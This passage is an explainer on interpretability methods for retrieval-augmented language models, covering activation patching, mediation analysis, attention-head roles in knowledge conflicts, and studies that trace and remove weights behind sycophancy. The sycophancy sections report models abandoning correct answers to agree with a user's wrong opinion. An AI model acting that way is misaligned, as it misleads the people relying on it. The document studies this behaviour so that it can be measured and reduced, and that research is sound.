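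To find such differences, researchers change the model's internal calculations as well as its input.

### The parts that researchers change

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers. These numbers are the model's activations. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, so the year on the history page can affect the numbers at the position where the answer begins. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, transform each token's numbers separately and seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

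### Activation patching and indirect effects

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. For the bridge, a tester could use two versions of the history page:

1. Run the model with the page that gives 1934, and save the activations.
2. Run it with the same page giving 1931, and record the probabilities of the two years.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one activation with the saved one from the first.
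4. Measure how far the answer moves towards 1934.

Causal mediation analysis treats the replaced activation as a mediator, a part through which the page's effect may pass. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, give the two formulas:

total effect = Y(X = 1) − Y(X = 0)

indirect effect = Y(X = 0, M as it was when X = 1) − Y(X = 0)

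In the bridge case, X is 1 if the page gives 1934 and 0 if it gives 1931, and M is the activation that the tester replaces. The outcome Y is the log-probability gap, log P(1934) − log P(1931). The probabilities below are invented.

| Run | P(1934) | P(1931) | Y | Change from first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page gives 1931 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −3.81 | 0 |
| Page gives 1934 | 0.80 | 0.10 | +2.08 | 5.89 (total effect) |
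| Page gives 1931, middle-layer activation at the year replaced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 3.81 (indirect effect) |
| Page gives 1931, one attention head replaced | 0.03 | 0.90 | −3.40 | 0.41 (indirect effect) |

The activation at the year accounts for 65% of the total effect and the head for 7%. Indirect effects don't have to add up to the total, because the same information may pass through several parts in turn and be counted at each one. The measured effects may also be too small when two parts can replace each other.

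Patching an activation from the 1934 run into the 1931 run tests whether it is enough to change the answer. Patching in the other direction tests whether the 1934 run's answer depends on that activation.

### Two mediation studies from 2024

Farahani and Johansson applied this method to Atlas, a model trained together with a retriever. They used about 1,250 facts of 27 kinds, such as capitals, birthplaces and the languages of books, and kept only facts that Atlas got right both with and without a document. Most tests used a one-sentence document in which they had replaced the true answer with a false one of the same kind.

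Atlas mostly copied the false answer. The activations at the replaced words had by far the largest indirect effects, and the middle feed-forward layers contributed more than attention did. The large effect at the replaced words partly follows from the test's design, because the two documents differed only in those words and any difference between the runs had to start there.

A second experiment tested how Atlas determines a document's relevance. Farahani and Johansson kept the false answer in the document and added random noise to the activations for the subject (such as "Iran") or the relation (such as "capital of"). The subject and the relation affected whether Atlas copied the answer about equally on average. In the early layers, restoring the original activations for the subject and relation had the most influence, and in later layers the influence shifted to the answer.

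A passage that names the subject of a question may supply the answer even if it doesn't address the question. When asked for the capital of Sweden, Atlas answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.98 after reading "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634", which doesn't mention a capital. But it answered "Stockholm" after reading that Milan became the capital of Italy. Farahani and Johansson warn that models without Atlas's retrieval training may behave differently.

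Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), a team from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts, tested Llama-2-7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) on 1,209 prompts about known facts, with and without a context written by GPT-4. They concluded in *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* that the models take a "shortcut" through the context and rely very little on memory. An earlier version of the work, *From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), reached the same conclusion.

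| Measure | Llama-2-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the indirect effect at the question's subject when context is added | About 10 times | About 35 times |
| Fall in attention from the subject to the final position | About 1.6 times | About 7 times |
| Loss of answer probability from blocking that attention, no context | 20% | 25% |
| The same loss with context | Under 5% | Under 5% |

The team measured the subject's last token because earlier work had found that it has the most influence on recall from memory. The results show that the models can answer without this route when the context supplies the answer. These results are weaker evidence that memory has stopped contributing.

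The first is overdetermination. The indirect effect here is the increase in the right answer's probability when the tester restores an activation after corrupting the subject. Suppose that probability is 0.90 in the intact run. If corruption lowers it to 0.10 without context but only to 0.85 with context, restoration can recover 0.80 without context and 0.05 with it. The indirect effect could therefore fall by a factor of 16 just because the context also supplies the answer, even if the model was also using its memory in the intact run.

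The other reason is that the model may draw on its memory by another route. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL can recall a fact from the subject's name in the context as well as in the question. A passage about a subject usually names it, so a fair test should block both mentions. Ghosh and colleagues list tests on real retrieved passages and on models above 13 billion parameters as future work.

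### Measuring influence with Jensen-Shannon divergence

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use one measure both to find the sentence behind an answer and to find the parts of the model that respond to it. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, with their average, A:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ A) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ A)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 bits for identical probability distributions and 1 bit for distributions that don't overlap. If the history page changes the probability of 1934 from 0.2 to 0.9 and that of 1931 from 0.8 to 0.1, the divergence is about 0.40 bits.

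The method uses leave-one-out scoring, but it sums the divergence at each token of the original response instead of measuring the change in log-probability. It then selects the sentence with the highest score.

Li and colleagues tested four Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on three question sets. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several facts, the method was about 10.7% more accurate on average than earlier methods. It takes about 95 runs for a typical MuSiQue context. ContextCite needed less compute with 32 runs but was less accurate, and it needed more compute with 256.

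Accuracy here means agreement with the sentence that the question set marks as supporting the answer. A model that already knew the answer might not have used that sentence, so a method can score well by picking a sentence that supports the answer but didn't cause it. Li and colleagues suggest a warning when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, which they take to mean that the answer came from memory or the passages were irrelevant. Scores could also be this low if several sentences contain the same information and can stand in for one another.

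To locate the parts of the model involved, they deleted the top-scoring sentence and measured the divergence at each attention head and feed-forward layer. This required the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the model into next-token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the later layers, and the highest-scoring feed-forward layers in the middle and later ones.

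Two checks compared these parts with random ones. Switching off the ten highest-scoring heads changed responses by an average of 2.23 on the divergence measure, versus 1.53 for ten random heads. Results for the random heads varied widely, with a spread of 0.76, so some random sets probably changed responses about as much as the top ten.

In the other check, they used 200 HotpotQA questions and weakened the five top-scoring heads and feed-forward layers in Qwen2-7B whenever those parts pushed away from the response. This cut their output to as little as 70% of normal. The share of answers that contradicted the truth despite having it in the context fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, compared with 12.7% when random parts were weakened. The improvement is about ten questions, which is encouraging but a small basis for a claim about controlling RAG systems.

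Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens on all 31 of their models and found that whether a model favored the answer from the context or from its memory became clear only in the second half of the layers. But the lens can miss earlier steps because it detects only information already in a form the model could output as a word.

### Do some heads serve memory and others context?

Jin and colleagues proposed that some attention heads in the later layers, called memory heads, recall the answer learned in training, while others, called context heads, retrieve the answer from the text. In their account, a knowledge conflict arises when the two kinds of head send different answers to the final position.

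Their evidence came from GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, and GPT-J. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking the final position's attention to the false capital in the context made its answer more likely, and blocking attention to the country's name there made it less likely. They then ranked the heads and removed those that favoured the unwanted source. Across eight models, removing heads that favoured context raised the average rate of answering from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing heads that favoured memory raised the average rate of answering from context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

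Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that many attention heads do not have fixed roles, so checking which heads were active may not show which source drove an answer. They built the ParaConflict question set, which presents a false claim either as a single sentence or as a fluent paragraph of supporting detail. In Gemma-2b, they switched off heads one at a time and picked the four whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer when the claim was a single sentence.

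| Head (layer, number) | Effect of removal, one sentence | Effect of removal, fluent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads reversed their effect even though the claim was the same. A head's role therefore depends on the input text, and a label from one kind of conflict may be wrong for another. The paper calls all four "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the context would be a memory head under the earlier definition, but the reversal holds under either name.

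Removing several heads also had unexpected results. With fluent paragraphs, the intact model gave the answer from memory a probability of 0.03. Removing the single head with the largest effect raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Li, Chen and Tong explain that removing an early head changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently. They proved that this can happen in a simplified two-layer model, where removing the first head makes the second supply memorised facts instead of copying from the context.

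The model can still be steered. The Just Run Twice method chooses heads whose effects point the same way in every kind of conflict. It saves those heads' outputs in one run and adds scaled copies of them in a second, so that earlier changes don't distort the saved outputs. On prompts with fluent false paragraphs, the method raised Gemma's average accuracy from 0.2% to 73.4%, compared with 42.4% for the head-removal method of Jin and colleagues. Controlling an answer therefore doesn't require heads with fixed roles, so success at it isn't evidence that such heads exist.

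### Where a user's opinion enters

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used patching to trace user pressure. They chose science questions that a model answered correctly alone but got wrong after a user stated a wrong opinion. They then copied activations at the final position from the plain run into the run with the opinion, one layer at a time, and calculated how much of the correct answer's lead returned:

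recovery = (lead after patching − lead with opinion) ÷ (lead without opinion − lead with opinion)

A control prompt contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two answer options, so the model's letter changed for a legitimate reason. In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery began at about layer 12 with the opinion and at layer 17 in the control. The opinion therefore reached the final position before the model retrieved an answer.

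A few heads in the earlier layers carried most of this signal. Switching them off removed most of the sycophancy and barely lowered accuracy on plain questions. The signal was spread over more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In Llama, eight of the ten most important heads were the same for general knowledge questions without answer options, so they weren't just responding to option letters.

Asking "Are you sure?" involved a different set of attention heads, which suppressed the original answer and promoted a revised one. This supports testing a user's doubt and a user's asserted answer separately, as two kinds of pressure. But heads that carry an answer stated by a user might also carry one stated by a textbook.

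### Removing the weights that support sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested that possibility by removing weights, the fixed numbers that a model learns in training. They chose weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely the sycophantic reply would become if w were zero:

score = −w × (rate of change of the loss as w changes)

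The loss is the negative log-probability of the reply, so a high score means that a weight supports sycophancy. The researchers also scored weights on 512 ordinary questions and instructions, and protected the weights that mattered most for those. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring unprotected weights to zero, about one in every ten million weights in the model. As a control, they removed 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model.

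The table gives results for Llama. The first three rows show how often it gave in to the user, and the others show accuracy.

| Test | Original | Chosen weights removed | Random weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's claim, wording used to choose the weights | 57.4% | 37.5% | 57.4% |
| User pushes back after the answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 84.7% |
| User gives an argument | 89.7% | 55.4% | 89.3% |
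| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 62.4% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.0% | 57.7% | 57.1% |
| Python problems (HumanEval+) | 64.0% | 64.6% | 61.6% |

Sycophancy fell by a similar amount in Qwen, though its scores on MMLU and HumanEval+ also fell by almost four points each. Both models could still learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so the removal hadn't damaged their use of context in general. The removal did not consistently reduce excessive praise or validation of users, which may depend on other weights.

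But the models also became less responsive to credible sources. When Llama's first answer was wrong and a reliable source gave the right one, the log-odds of the right answer rose by 6.14 in the original model and by 2.86 after the removal. When the user gave the right answer, the increases were 5.91 and 2.95. The weights chosen for deference to users therefore mattered at least as much for useful corrections from other sources.

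Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama were the same as before. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples, about 70% of the weights in Qwen and 85% in Llama were the same. Weights chosen for recalling facts overlapped with the sycophancy weights by only about 1%.

Removing these weights may not separate a user effect from a document effect. If the bridge assistant stops answering 1934 after the removal, the user's remark, the history page or both may have lost their influence. To find out which, the tester would have to repeat the removal with only the page in the input, and again with only the remark.

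Some of the overlap may occur simply because the shared weights partly handle any option mentioned in the prompt. The user's claims and the sources' claims both referred to a particular option in a multiple-choice question, while the factual recall control had no options or claims. A control that mentioned an option without endorsing or doubting it would help rule this out.

The two effects may still be separable. The ordinary examples used to protect weights included no corrections from reliable sources, so the method wasn't designed to spare the weights behind them. Adding such corrections would test whether a model can become less deferential to users and still accept good evidence. Most of the sources were just sentences in a prompt, such as "a standard authoritative textbook states that the answer is" a certain option, so the same test still needs to be run with full retrieved passages.

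### Limits of internal interventions

An intervention can push a model into a state it never reaches with real input. Setting a head's output to zero or adding noise is especially likely to do this. Patching uses activations from a real run, but combining them with those from another run can still produce a mixture no prompt would.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) added a fixed set of numbers, called a direction, to Llama-3.1-8B's activations to try to make it follow the system prompt over the user when the two conflicted on format or style. With one setting, an automatic checker counted 27.6% of replies as following the system prompt, but 98.3% of all replies were repetitive loops. A tester should therefore read the replies before counting a changed answer as evidence.

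Their work also shows that finding information inside a model is different from finding what causes its answer. At the layer they tested, the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the rate of following the system prompt only from 13.2% to 15.6% of coherent replies, while an average of four other directions raised it to 53.0%. Similarly, even if a program can read "1934" in the activations, the model may not use that information to answer.

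When one part of a model is removed, other parts can compensate, just as a backup passage can make up for a missing one. Shapira and colleagues scored each weight separately and acknowledge that two weights with small scores could have a large effect together. They measured the effects of removing the weights they chose, but their list of weights may be incomplete.

All these methods need access to the model's activations or weights, which companies don't provide for their closed models. Shapira and colleagues could test how Claude and GPT models responded to users and sources, but could remove weights only from the two open models. If a commercial bridge assistant and an open model respond to the same input changes in the same way, patching the open model can suggest an explanation for both, though the commercial model might compute its answers differently.
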